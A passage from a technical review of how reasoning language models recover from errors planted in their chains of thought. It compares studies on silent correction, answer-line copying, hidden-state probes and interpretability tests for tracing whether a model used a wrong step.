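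The vector also affected how well models corrected planted errors. To give models more chances to check their work, the researchers inserted "Wait" whenever a model tried to end its thinking section. This raised accuracy for all four models, and adding the vector raised it further. On GSM8K with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just over 50% with it subtracted. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The planted text puts her total allowance at $30. Unsteered R1-32B checked that 70 + 30 = 100 and kept its wrong answer of $70. With the vector added, it wrote that 5 × 8 is 40 and corrected the answer to $60.

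In all of these printed examples, the model writes out its corrections. The vector comes from runs in which the model never mentioned the error, yet adding it makes the model express doubt in its chain of thought. This is evidence that the hidden states behind silent correction have something in common with those behind open doubt. It also means that the gains can't be credited to silent correction.

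Subtracting the vector comes closer to testing whether silent corrections depend on it. On the GSM8K training problems, R1-32B's accuracy fell from 79% to 70% and R1-14B's from 81% to 74%. Since these models rarely correct a planted error while thinking, most of the remaining right answers were probably silent corrections. Most recoveries therefore seem to persist when the vector is subtracted at this strength, although Phan and colleagues write that the ability it captures drives error correction.

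The results on unedited problems are harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues report consistent gains across four benchmarks, but R1-14B lost a point on GSM8K and Qwen3-4B lost less than a point on MATH. The two competition sets, AIME 2024 and 2025, have 30 problems each, so a typical gain of 3.3 points is one problem. The paper also reports Qwen3-4B's unsteered accuracy on unedited GSM8K as 57.7% in this experiment and 96.0% elsewhere. Different sampling settings are unlikely to explain the 38-point gap.

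### Recovered and unrecovered runs

In an appendix, the researchers tested whether the probe detects recovery or only a corrupted trace. They took the original probe, which was trained to separate unedited runs from recovered ones, and applied it to hidden states from runs with planted errors that ended in a wrong answer. Depending on the model, it classified 64% to 68% of these failed runs as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that did recover.

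The probe classed 64% to 68% of the failures as recovered. Phan and colleagues compare this with the 50% that a random classifier would score, and conclude that the probe responds to recovery. But a probe that responded only to recovery should class almost no failures as recovered, while one that responded only to a corrupted trace would class almost all of them that way. The result is between the two and closer to the second. With the question hidden, the share fell to 34% for R1-32B and 46% for R1-14B, so how much the probe responds to each depends on the setting.

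They also trained a new probe to distinguish recovered from unrecovered runs, all with planted errors. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH. Both groups have a corrupted trace, so the corruption alone can't explain these scores. But the hidden states again come from the finished answers, and the text of those answers differs between the groups. A recovered answer contains 7 and $18 after a thinking section that ended with $20, while an unrecovered answer repeats the 6 and the $20. The probe may have picked up whether the answer contradicts the thinking section, which a careful reader could also see.

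Hidden states taken after the thinking section ends and before the first word of the answer would be more informative. If a probe could predict recovery from them, they would contain some sign of the error before the model redid the sum. That signal still might not cause the correction. Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted wrong traces, but they failed to repair errors by steering.

### Studies in which reasoning models fail to recover

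Other researchers have planted errors in the reasoning of these models and seen the models adopt them. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) altered digits in the results of otherwise correct traces. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) planted long stretches of useless or mistaken thinking. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted arguments for a particular wrong answer and measured whether the rest of the output was consistent. These designs differ in several ways from the one that produced the 55% to 78% figures.

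| Study | What the researchers planted | Where they put it | Difficulty of redoing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | One false calculation at the start | The model's thinking section | Low on GSM8K, higher on MATH |
| Cui and colleagues | Wrong digits in the results, with correct steps | The prompt, as the model's "previous thought" | High, with numbers of up to 15 digits |
| Yang and colleagues | Rambling, thoughts on another question, or a whole wrong solution | The model's thinking section | Often high, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science |
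| Han and colleagues | A plausible flawed argument for one wrong answer | The model's thinking section | Varied, from school mathematics to law |

The size of the numbers matters a great deal. Cui and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1's correct solution to 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, changed one digit of the result in the trace, and pasted the trace back into the prompt. The model worked through the multiplication again, and every partial sum they print is correct until the last line. There it had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the altered figure from the prompt. This error is as silent as a restoration error but is its reverse, because correct steps lead to a wrong result that the model took from the prompt.

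On six word problems with large numbers, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao copied the altered digit every time they gave an answer. OpenAI's o1 copied it about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. These rates are very rough, because DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering on three of the six problems.

Even when the prompt stated that the earlier thinking was wrong and that the model should ignore it, DeepSeek-R1 still copied the digit about two thirds of the time. It avoided copying it only when the researchers made its answer begin with a statement that its previous thinking was incorrect. The model also spent far less time thinking when given the earlier thinking, and the researchers think it relied on the given result and checked it only superficially.

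Larger alterations were easier to catch, as Yee and colleagues had found in ordinary models. In one run, a model explicitly wrote that its total differed from the earlier one by $3,000 and that the earlier trace contained a small error. Redoing 3 + 4 takes almost no computation, so the R1 models could replace a wrong 6 without any visible extra steps. A 15-digit sum takes many steps, and copying the result is much easier than recomputing it.

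Yang and colleagues planted text that made up an entire line of thought in R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on mathematics, science and programming. They left the thinking section open so that the models could change course. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% relative to its original value. One kind of planted text was a complete wrong solution by a weaker model, often with a confident final result. For example, the planted thinking for a problem whose answer is 3/56 concluded that it was 1/9.

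Adding "But wait, let me think again" after such wrong solutions raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only to about half its usual level at most. Telling models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Models were also much worse at judging a wrong solution than at solving the problem. This result fits the idea that models often recover by solving the problem again, without finding the error.

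A manual check of the 70-billion-parameter model supports this idea. The planted text was the opening tenth of a trace about an unrelated question. In 16 of the 30 runs that ended on the right answer, the model noted in its thinking section that it was working on the wrong question. In another 9, the thinking section never got back on track, and the model recovered by reasoning about the actual question in its final response. The remaining 5 were lucky guesses. The 9 runs look like hidden self-correction, and another team found similar runs with a different kind of planted text. Such runs also occurred when the planted text could not supply the numbers, so the model must have gone back to the question.

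In 28 of 30 failed runs, the model continued with the unrelated topic. It re-evaluated at least once in all but one of the failures, but only within the wrong line of thought. With these short unrelated openings, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Small models had no such advantage in hidden self-correction among the R1 models, where R1-8B recovered least often on both GSM8K and MATH. Recovering from an arithmetic slip and returning to the original question therefore seem to be different abilities.

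### When a correction counts as a failure

Han and colleagues did not measure recovery, so their headline figure, that 49.7% of outputs from 12 open models were unfaithful, isn't a failure rate in the same sense. They had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems and placed it in the models' thinking sections. An output counts as faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- The model's original output, without the planted reasoning, has to reach the same conclusion throughout or openly explain any change.
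- The output after the planted reasoning has to do the same, so a model that departs from the flawed argument must point out what was wrong with it.
- The planted reasoning has to change the conclusion of the model's thinking or its final answer.

A model that follows the flawed argument to a wrong answer can meet all three conditions. A silent correction breaks the second, so a model that recovers this way scores lower. Han and colleagues partly attribute the low scores in mathematics (28%) and programming (24%) to silent corrections, since in these subjects a model has to fix a local error before it can finish.

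Suppose a model answers a problem correctly, then receives the flawed argument, openly rejects it and returns to its original answer. Under the third condition of the published formula, this response is also unfaithful, because neither the model's thinking nor its answer has changed. The paper nevertheless includes a self-correction among its examples of faithful responses, so the researchers may have applied the rule less strictly. Lack of influence was the main cause of failure in mathematics (54%), and some of these failures may be open corrections that users would welcome.

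The same problem affects the comparison of training methods. Han and colleagues compared versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B that had learned only from worked examples with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the score fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that rewarding right answers does nothing to encourage a coherent trace. But such rewards could also make a model better at resisting a planted argument, which would lower its score under the formula.

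In their data, 62% of the unexplained changes in output after planted reasoning in mathematics fell between the end of the thinking section and the explanation that follows it, which is where Phan and colleagues found silent corrections. Across all tasks, R1-32B, which both teams tested, had 63% of its unexplained changes at that point. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models had over 85% of theirs much earlier, where the planted text ends and the model's own thinking begins. Most of the changes at both points are probably recoveries, because the planted reasoning was always wrong, though a change could in principle go from right to wrong. If so, where a model silently drops an error depends heavily on its family.

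Han and colleagues also treat cases in which only the final answer differs from the original run as a sign of silent correction. These made up 9.4% of the mathematics cases where the planted reasoning had any influence, more than in any other task. This evidence is doubtful, because if the original answer was right, a changed answer is a new mistake. Silent correction would normally leave the answer unchanged even though the thinking had changed for the worse, which happened in 12.0% of the cases.

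Closed models are harder to test because their developers don't let outsiders write into the thinking section. Han and colleagues instead presented the flawed reasoning as an earlier reply by the model and asked it to continue. On the mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 only 13.3%. GPT-5.1 often treated the text as "the user's reasoning" and criticised it, as Gemini 3 Flash had done with the planted sums of Aravindan and Kejriwal. By the formula, Claude's high score means that it mostly abandoned its original conclusion, so it probably followed the flawed arguments to wrong answers. Claude had lost no accuracy when Aravindan and Kejriwal planted a single false equation. Evidently, a model finds it much harder to reject a complete argument for a wrong answer when the argument is presented as its own words.

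## How a right answer can follow a wrong step

Recovery rates measure how often a right answer follows a mistake, but they don't show where the answer came from. Suppose a model is asked how many pens a teacher has left after starting with 12 boxes of 8 and giving away 15. The model writes 12 × 8 = 86 and then answers 81. The true product is 96, and 96 − 15 = 81, so the answer is right. If the model had used its 86, it would have answered 71.

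At least seven routes lead from 86 to 81. They draw on different information, and in several of them the model revises nothing.

### Recomputing from numbers still in the text

The model can multiply again. The 12 and the 8 appear in the question and again in the trace just before the false product, so attention can make them available at any later position. If the next line is 96 − 15 = 81, the model has probably recomputed the product. This is a correction because the value the model works with has changed, but as in the problem about Janet's eggs, the model may never have detected a mistake.

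*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested when a model uses the question by replacing the hidden states at the question's tokens, one layer at a time, with those from another version of the problem. Replacing them in the earlier layers changed the answer. The model had extracted which operations to perform by layer 36 and the numbers by layer 40, so later replacements had no effect. The problems contained a distracting remark rather than a wrong step, but the experiment shows the kind of access to the question that a model needs to recompute an answer.

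### Copying a value that is already there

In the pens trace, 96 never appears, so the model has no correct value to copy. If it had instead written 12 × 8 = 96 and then, a line later, "so there are 86 pens", attention could retrieve the 96 from the earlier line without any multiplication. GPT-4 recovered from almost every error of this kind, where the correct value is already in the text and a reader can find it too.

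Models also copy wrong numbers. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied how three small models turn a finished trace into an answer. Liu began the model's reply with a solution to a GSM8K problem, sometimes with altered numbers. Liu then added the mark that GSM8K puts before an answer and let the model write the answer. The table gives the share of right answers on problems the models had solved unaided.

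| What the model had in its reply | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Right steps, with a wrong number in place of the answer | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| The whole right solution | 100% | 100% | 60% |

When the answer was cut off, Qwen could finish 40% of the problems from the remaining steps, and most of these needed only one more operation. When a wrong number replaced the answer, Qwen copied it 92% of the time and its accuracy fell to 8%. Qwen therefore usually copied the number it was given, even when it could have computed the right answer.

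Qwen and Llama copied a wrong last number in nearly nine out of ten cases when it followed "the answer is", but in only 21% and 34% of cases when it followed "Note:". When the models wrote their own solutions, the final answer matched the last number of the trace in at least 96% of cases, and in 91% to 96% of cases on problems they got wrong. Silent corrections in the last line are therefore rare in models this small.

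### The answer line and tests with corrupted steps

Copying creates a problem for researchers who put errors into a trace to find out which steps matter. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 81." If the experimenters change 96 to 86 in an earlier step but leave that line alone, a model can answer 81 by copying the last line. Garcia tested this by combining right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines. The table gives the share of right answers on GSM8K problems, first for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, then for Qwen3 with 8 billion.

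| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Right steps** | 100%, 100% | 40%, 35% |
| **Wrong steps** | 95%, 99% | 2%, 5% |

Almost every answer in the lower left cell is correct despite wrong steps, and copying the last line is enough to explain this. A study that counted such answers as silent corrections would find silent correction nearly everywhere.

Garcia also repeated a common form of the test, which corrupts the first, middle or last third of a solution and measures the loss of accuracy. When the solutions included a sentence stating the answer, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 97% on intact solutions, 98% with the first third corrupted, 97% with the middle corrupted and 21% with the end corrupted. The 76-point loss from corrupting the end depended mostly on that sentence, so it doesn't show that the calculation happens in the last steps. When Garcia removed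 only that sentence, the model scored 96% on intact solutions and 92% with the end corrupted. Corrupting the middle now caused the largest loss, 6 points.

The factor of 19 is rough because the 4-point figure it divides by is so small. Among 300 problems, corrupting the end turned 18 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. But the difference between 76 points and 4 is far too large to be chance, and it supports Garcia's conclusion that such tests largely measure the position of the answer line.

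The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret because replacing the answer line can itself disrupt their answers. With Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one replacement sentence made the model put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A later, neutral sentence cut accuracy on intact solutions from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore compared only the 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the answer line. On those problems, corrupting the end of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it. In a DeepSeek-distilled model on MATH problems, the loss fell from 63 points to 3.

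Larger models follow a wrong answer line less often. On the same set of problems, each with right steps and a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed it in 30%. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, since Qwen3 followed the wrong line in 48% of cases at 14 billion. The 32-billion model could also solve 30% of the problems from the question alone, so it didn't always need the written steps to find the answer. Garcia tested no frontier model.

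Liu's figures for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters look much lower. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters copied a wrong final number in only about 10% of cases, against Garcia's 59%. Liu added the wrong number after a complete solution that still ended with the right answer, whereas Garcia replaced the answer line itself.

The results of Phan and colleagues seem to conflict more seriously with Garcia's. Their DeepSeek-distilled models often gave a right answer after a thinking section with a wrong conclusion, but Garcia's DeepSeek-distilled model, similar in size to their smallest, followed a wrong last line in 98 of 100 cases. One likely reason is that Phan's models wrote out a new solution before answering, which gave them a chance to recompute that a model doesn't have when it goes straight to an answer.

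Garcia recommends three checks for studies that keep the rest of the trace after a planted error. Researchers should show that the model does much worse without the trace, record where the trace states the answer, and corrupt each part of the trace in turn.

### Recalling a memorised answer

The model may have seen the pens problem during training and stored the answer, 81, in its weights. In that case, it uses the 12 and the 8 only to identify the problem. It doesn't use the incorrect product, 86, so it hasn't corrected anything. A recalled answer would typically appear without working, as in "So 81 pens remain."

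Dziri and colleagues attributed restored values to memorisation in 2023, but models still often recovered from planted errors on the rewritten problems of Phan and colleagues. Small models also show little sign of having memorised whole answers to GSM8K, although the benchmark has been public for years. Without a chain of thought, Garcia's 3-billion-parameter model answered only 6% of the problems correctly.

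A further experiment by Garcia supports the same conclusion. Garcia stopped this model after each step of its solution and asked for the answer immediately. It was right on 2% of problems after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step. Recall and an answer worked out in advance are therefore both poor explanations of how a model like this reaches a right answer after a wrong step. The result doesn't carry over to a frontier model, which can solve a problem as easy as the pens one without writing anything.

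### A slip in writing

A model may compute 96 and still write 86. The simplest cause is sampling. If the model gives 96 a probability of 95% and 86 a probability of 3%, it will write 86 about three times in a hundred. This can't happen when a program always picks the most probable token, so any such error must then come from inside the network.

The wrong digit in 86 is consistent with a lost carry. In the school method for 8 × 12, 8 × 2 = 16 leaves a 6 and carries a 1, and 8 × 1 plus the carry gives 9. Without the carry, the result is 86. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) explains errors in addition this way, attributing a digit that is one too low to a lost carry and a digit that is one too high to an invented one. A model can also reach a right result in one layer and lose it in the next. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that in over 10% of cases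 in division problems, the fifth layer of a small Llama model corrupted a correct result that was readable one layer earlier.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether a model's hidden states encode the correct result even when its answer is wrong. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model 800 sums of three-digit numbers, chosen so that about half of its answers were wrong. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer. Both used the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. A plain linear probe failed, but probes that treat the ten digits as points on a circle exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers for both digits. If half the test answers were wrong, the probe for the correct digit must have been right in at least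 four fifths of those cases.

A probe could in principle do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues argue against this because probes could read the digits of both input numbers almost perfectly at layer 5, but could read the correct sum only in much later layers. They conclude that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the right result, which is a weaker claim than that the model knows the answer and writes something else. The method was also 80% to 90% accurate on 685 steps of written reasoning from addition problems.

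In the pens trace, then, some information about 96 could remain in the hidden state at the equals sign. Later positions can attend to that state as well as to the written 86, so the model could subtract 15 from 96 and answer 81. The trace would contain a silent correction, even though the value inside the model had been 96 all along. Sun and colleagues did not test whether later steps use the value that their probes found.

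### A wrong step that nothing used

The 86 may have no effect on the answer. A capable model can compute 12 × 8 − 15 internally as one calculation and get 81, while the written product serves as an explanation for the reader. The right answer then comes from the numbers in the question, as it does in recomputing, but the model has not replaced the 86, because its answer never depended on it.

Changing a value in a model's written reasoning usually changes the answer if the model needs that value. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to write out long multiplications, then altered single numbers in its traces. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8,493 × 7, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry implies. In 7,967 × 1,000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the model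 still gave the correct partial result, 7,967. When multiplying by 1, the model apparently copies the other number and skips the written digits. These shortcuts were the most common reason that altering a number didn't have the expected effect.

Larger models can also write steps that they don't use. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each step affected the final answer in eleven models. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote for MATH problems had almost no effect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on traces in which a tenth of the tokens in the opening sentences were shuffled. These models were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean traces, but none of the traces they wrote passed a validity check. The paper notes that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

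### Two errors that cancel

The model can use the wrong value, 86, from the text and make a second mistake that cancels the first. If it writes 86 − 15 = 81, the subtraction result is ten too high, and the multiplication result was ten too low. As in the earlier example of 7 × 49, the model has not corrected anything.

The same line could come from a model that still held 96 internally, so the text alone can't separate the two explanations, but their frequencies can. If a model gets one subtraction in 100 wrong, and one in ten of those mistakes gives exactly 81, errors would cancel in one of every thousand traces that contain the 86. That might account for a few cases among thousands of unedited answers, but not for the recovery rates above 50% that follow planted errors.

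### A signal that the step was wrong

The model may also represent in its hidden states that something is wrong with 12 × 8 = 86, which comes closest to what people mean by noticing a mistake. But this error signal does not contain the correct product, 96. The model still has to recompute, copy or recall that number, so the signal can only prompt one of the other routes.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced such a signal in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a short word problem with a worked solution and had to call it valid or invalid. In some solutions the sum was wrong (5 + 8 = 16), and in others the sum was right but the last sentence gave 16 apples instead of 13. The models correctly judged about 60% to 99% of the pairs of right and wrong solutions. Fewer than 0.1% of each model's connections were enough to reproduce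 this behaviour.

Attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads were crucial for detecting errors. An attention head is a unit that determines which earlier tokens to draw on, and these heads checked whether the numbers written in a solution agreed with each other. They sit in the lower and middle layers, while the models compute the sum mostly in higher layers, so the check happens before the right result is fully available. When the researchers fed activations from higher layers back into lower ones, the models became much better at finding errors.

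This kind of check would help little in the pens trace. The text gives 86 as the only product, so the heads have no second number to compare it with. They could respond only after the model had written 96 or 81, and by then the model would already have reached the right value by another route.

### Natural errors and planted errors

A slip in writing can't explain how a model recovers from an error that experimenters planted, because the model didn't write the error. The right value may still be in the hidden states, since a model computes a prediction at every position, including positions in text that someone else wrote. If experimenters plant 12 × 8 = 86, a capable model probably predicts 96 at the equals sign. A probe that found 96 there would show that the model had done the multiplication before it processed the 86.

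A model is also less likely to recompute correctly after its own errors than after planted ones, as the unedited runs of Phan and colleagues suggested. Sun and colleagues asked their model to redo the steps that a probe had flagged as wrong. It corrected at most 12% of 178 real errors, even though the prompt described the step as suspicious. It almost never introduced an error into the 22 correct steps that the probe had flagged by mistake.

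Training on planted errors doesn't seem to remove this difficulty. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), such training did not produce reliable self-correction. The paper compared errors from an automatic generator with errors that a trained model had made itself. It cut each trace just after its first error and checked whether the next step admitted a mistake and the step after that was right. The models never corrected a step without first writing that they had made a mistake, so silent correction did not occur in that setting.

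### Tests that separate the routes

The routes should lead to different results when researchers change the pens problem or its trace. No single test identifies the route, but together the tests can rule out most routes.

| Test | Prediction | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new problem with the same structure | Recall fails; recomputing and copying still work | Yes. Phan and colleagues found that recoveries remained common |
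| Remove the operands, hiding 12 and 8 from everything after the error | Recomputing fails; recall and a product already held in the hidden states can survive | Only in part. Phan and colleagues hid the question, but the operands stayed in the trace |
| Repeat the error, with 86 written twice | Recovery gets harder if the model weighs or compares written numbers; recall should not change | Yes, for GPT-4 only. Yee and colleagues found a sharp fall |
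| Force a bare answer right after the error | 71 points to propagation, 86 to copying the last number, and 81 to recall or internal calculation | Only in part. Phan and colleagues stopped the thinking there but let the model write out its working |
| Look for 96 in the hidden states | Its presence before the answer fits a slip or an internal recalculation | Only in part. Sun and colleagues did so for first digits in addition, without following the value to a later correction |

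Forcing the model to answer right after the error would be especially informative because each outcome would produce a different number. In Liu's experiments, the model must also answer right after an altered number, but that number appears where the final answer belongs. In the pens problem, the test would put the error one step earlier, when the model still has to subtract 15.

Running the tests on the same model and the same errors would be more useful than repeating any one of them. For example, if the model recovers on new problems, it is unlikely to be recalling the answer, but it could be either recomputing the wrong step or not using it. If hiding the operands then stopped the recoveries, the model must have gone back to them after the error.

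### Following the value inside the model

To settle this, researchers would have to find the right value inside a model after a wrong step and show that it produced the answer. None of the work above does this for a silent correction, though several studies do part of it.

Liu studied how a small Llama model copies numbers from its trace by switching off attention heads. Switching off the five heads that drew most on the answer lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads made no difference. None of the 21 wrong answers was a copy of another number in the trace, and 14 were exactly two or three times the right answer, which suggests that the model fell back on calculating and made mistakes. The copying was less localised in Qwen, where Liu had to switch off about 17 heads to halve performance.

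*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) located the source of a naturally occurring error. A model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9), which is −41, but answered −42. The researchers suspected that it had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with multiplication just before the faulty step, the model calculated correctly. Because the researchers made the correction, the experiment shows how an error arises but not how a model recovers by itself.

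A correction that the model wrote out has been easier to trace. In one trace analysed in *Thought Anchors*, the model first proposed that a number takes 20 bits to write in binary, then rechecked and got 19. *Thought Anchors* blocked attention to one sentence at a time and found links from the wrong proposal to the recheck, from the recheck to the sentence that noted the discrepancy, and from the wrong proposal to the explanation of why it was wrong. The same method could test whether a silently corrected 96 depends on the written 86 at all.

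*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from prompts with misspelt or replaced words, and its method would also suit the pens trace. It patches activations between a clean run and a damaged one, first at the damaged positions and then at all the others, to find which positions matter at each layer. For the pens trace, the clean run would contain 96 and the damaged run 86. If inserting the hidden states of the 96 into the damaged run barely changed the probability of 81, the model was not relying on the written product.

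The main obstacle is length. Tracing every internal step of a long chain of thought takes a lot of computation, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). A trace as short as the pens one avoids this, but a strong model rarely makes a natural mistake on such an easy problem.

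## Error signals in hidden states

A model could use an internal signal to fix a mistake only if its hidden states differ after a wrong step and that difference changes what it writes next. Yuan and colleagues call a signal diagnostic if an observer can use it to tell that a trace is wrong, and causal if changing it redirects the reasoning. They found a strong signal, but using it improved answers by at most a few points, so they concluded that it is only diagnostic.

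### A probe for wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on traces from 100 MATH problems, labelling each trace right or wrong by its final answer alone. They fitted a separate probe at each layer and penalised large weights to limit memorisation. They chose the layer where the probe did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a probe on four fifths of the problems and tests it on the rest. For Qwen2.5-3B this was layer 27 of 36. They then compared the probe with other ways of detecting wrong answers on 200 new problems.

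| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is right | 0.721 |
| Probability of the trace's own tokens | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence from 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

In one example, Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It worked out 260 litres a day, but multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe's estimated chance of an error was 0.93. Of all wrong traces, 65% had a stated confidence of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5.

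The probe worked less evenly across the nine models. In cross-validation its AUROC was above 0.9 for five of them and between 0.67 and 0.88 for the other four. Yuan and colleagues report scores on new problems for only five models, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the score fell from 0.918 to 0.724.

The best score, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, is suspicious because this model solved only 33% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The study's listed settings cap each chain of thought at 512 tokens, which may have cut off long solutions before they reached an answer. A probe at the last token could then score well by detecting whether a trace had finished. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many traces the cap cut off.

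A probe on the first step avoids this problem. On Qwen2.5-3B, it reached an AUROC of 0.787 using the hidden state from the end of that step, while a classifier that used only the step's words reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap of about 0.2 as information that the model conceals. They also say that the first step gives 98% of the full trace's performance, but that figure comes from a smaller test with 89 cases, in which the full trace scored 0.800, not 0.953.

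The comparison with the text classifier is also unequal because the hidden state after step one can hold information about the question, while the classifier received only the step. Some of the gap may therefore come from information that was visible in the question.

A better text classifier can perform nearly as well as a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The text classifier used eleven features of the whole trace, such as how often the model backtracks and where the answer appears. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, while the probes reached 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count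 as using information from the hidden states, and neither probe did.

### Knowing about a mistake, or facing a hard problem

A probe trained on final answers can score well just by detecting hard problems, because models get those wrong more often. Its accuracy therefore may not show that the model "knows it is wrong but does not say so", as Yuan and colleagues write. The first-step result fits this explanation, since a signal at step one can only be a forecast if the model has not yet made its mistake.

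To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and looked at the problems that had both right and wrong traces. They report Cohen's d, the gap between the average probe scores of right and wrong traces divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column uses this formula.

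| Model | Problems with both outcomes | d | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for d, which leaves out the 14B model. For the distilled reasoning model, correct traces scored as slightly more error-prone than incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of usable problems. Even in the better cases, the AUROC was near 0.65, far below 0.95.

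In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they had models solve each problem up to 12 times and used the probe to pick the attempt with the lowest error score. With 12 attempts, Qwen2.5-3B produced at least one right answer on 88% of the problems. The probe picked a right answer on 62% of the problems, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7B model, the probe scored 70% and random choice 72%. Across all the combinations they tried, the probe beat random choice by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

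Yuan and colleagues list choosing between finished attempts among their failed interventions, but this tests whether the probe can tell a right attempt from a wrong one on the same problem, not whether the signal is causal. A probe that could do this with an AUROC of 0.95 would have come much closer to 88%, so most of the headline score probably reflects differences between problems.

Very different failures can also lead to a wrong final answer. Subhnil and colleagues distinguished these failures by having the model continue a wrong trace several times from each of many points along it. They counted a point as recoverable if more than a tenth of the continuations from that point, or from some later point, reached the right answer.

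| Type of wrong trace | What the continuations do |
|---|---|
| Beyond the model's ability | They almost never succeed, even from the bare question |
| Lost at one step | They can succeed until one step, and almost never after it |
| Near miss | They can succeed from every point, although this trace ended wrong |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on final answers wrongly rated 81% of traces lost at one step, and 47% of near misses, as more likely right than wrong. A probe that detected mistakes should do well on traces lost at one step, since a particular step spoilt them. Another probe, trained on the same layers to predict how often continuations succeed, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. Its training differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

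Finding the step where the model lost the problem was harder still. This step usually comes late, on average about 70% to 75% of the way through the trace. A rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace's length was at least as accurate as any single probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did no better than this rule in any of ten runs, although an average of five probes beat the rule under one training variant. Subhnil and colleagues caution that 4 to 16 continuations per point give noisy labels, and that they sometimes read the hidden state too early in the text. The hidden states may therefore contain a sign of this step that the probes missed.

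### Probes for a single wrong step

Labels for individual steps avoid some of these problems. Sun and colleagues turned their digit probes for three-digit sums into error detectors. A detector predicted an error when the probe for the model's own first digit and the probe for the correct first digit gave different digits. Most detectors were more than 90% accurate on a test set where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on bare sums were still about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems.

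This is better evidence than a label for the whole trace, because the probes disagree about a single sum and neither was trained on examples marked as errors. But Sun and colleagues took the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model had written its result. The detector therefore finds a conflict that precedes the error, and provides little evidence about whether the model registers a wrong number once it is in the text.

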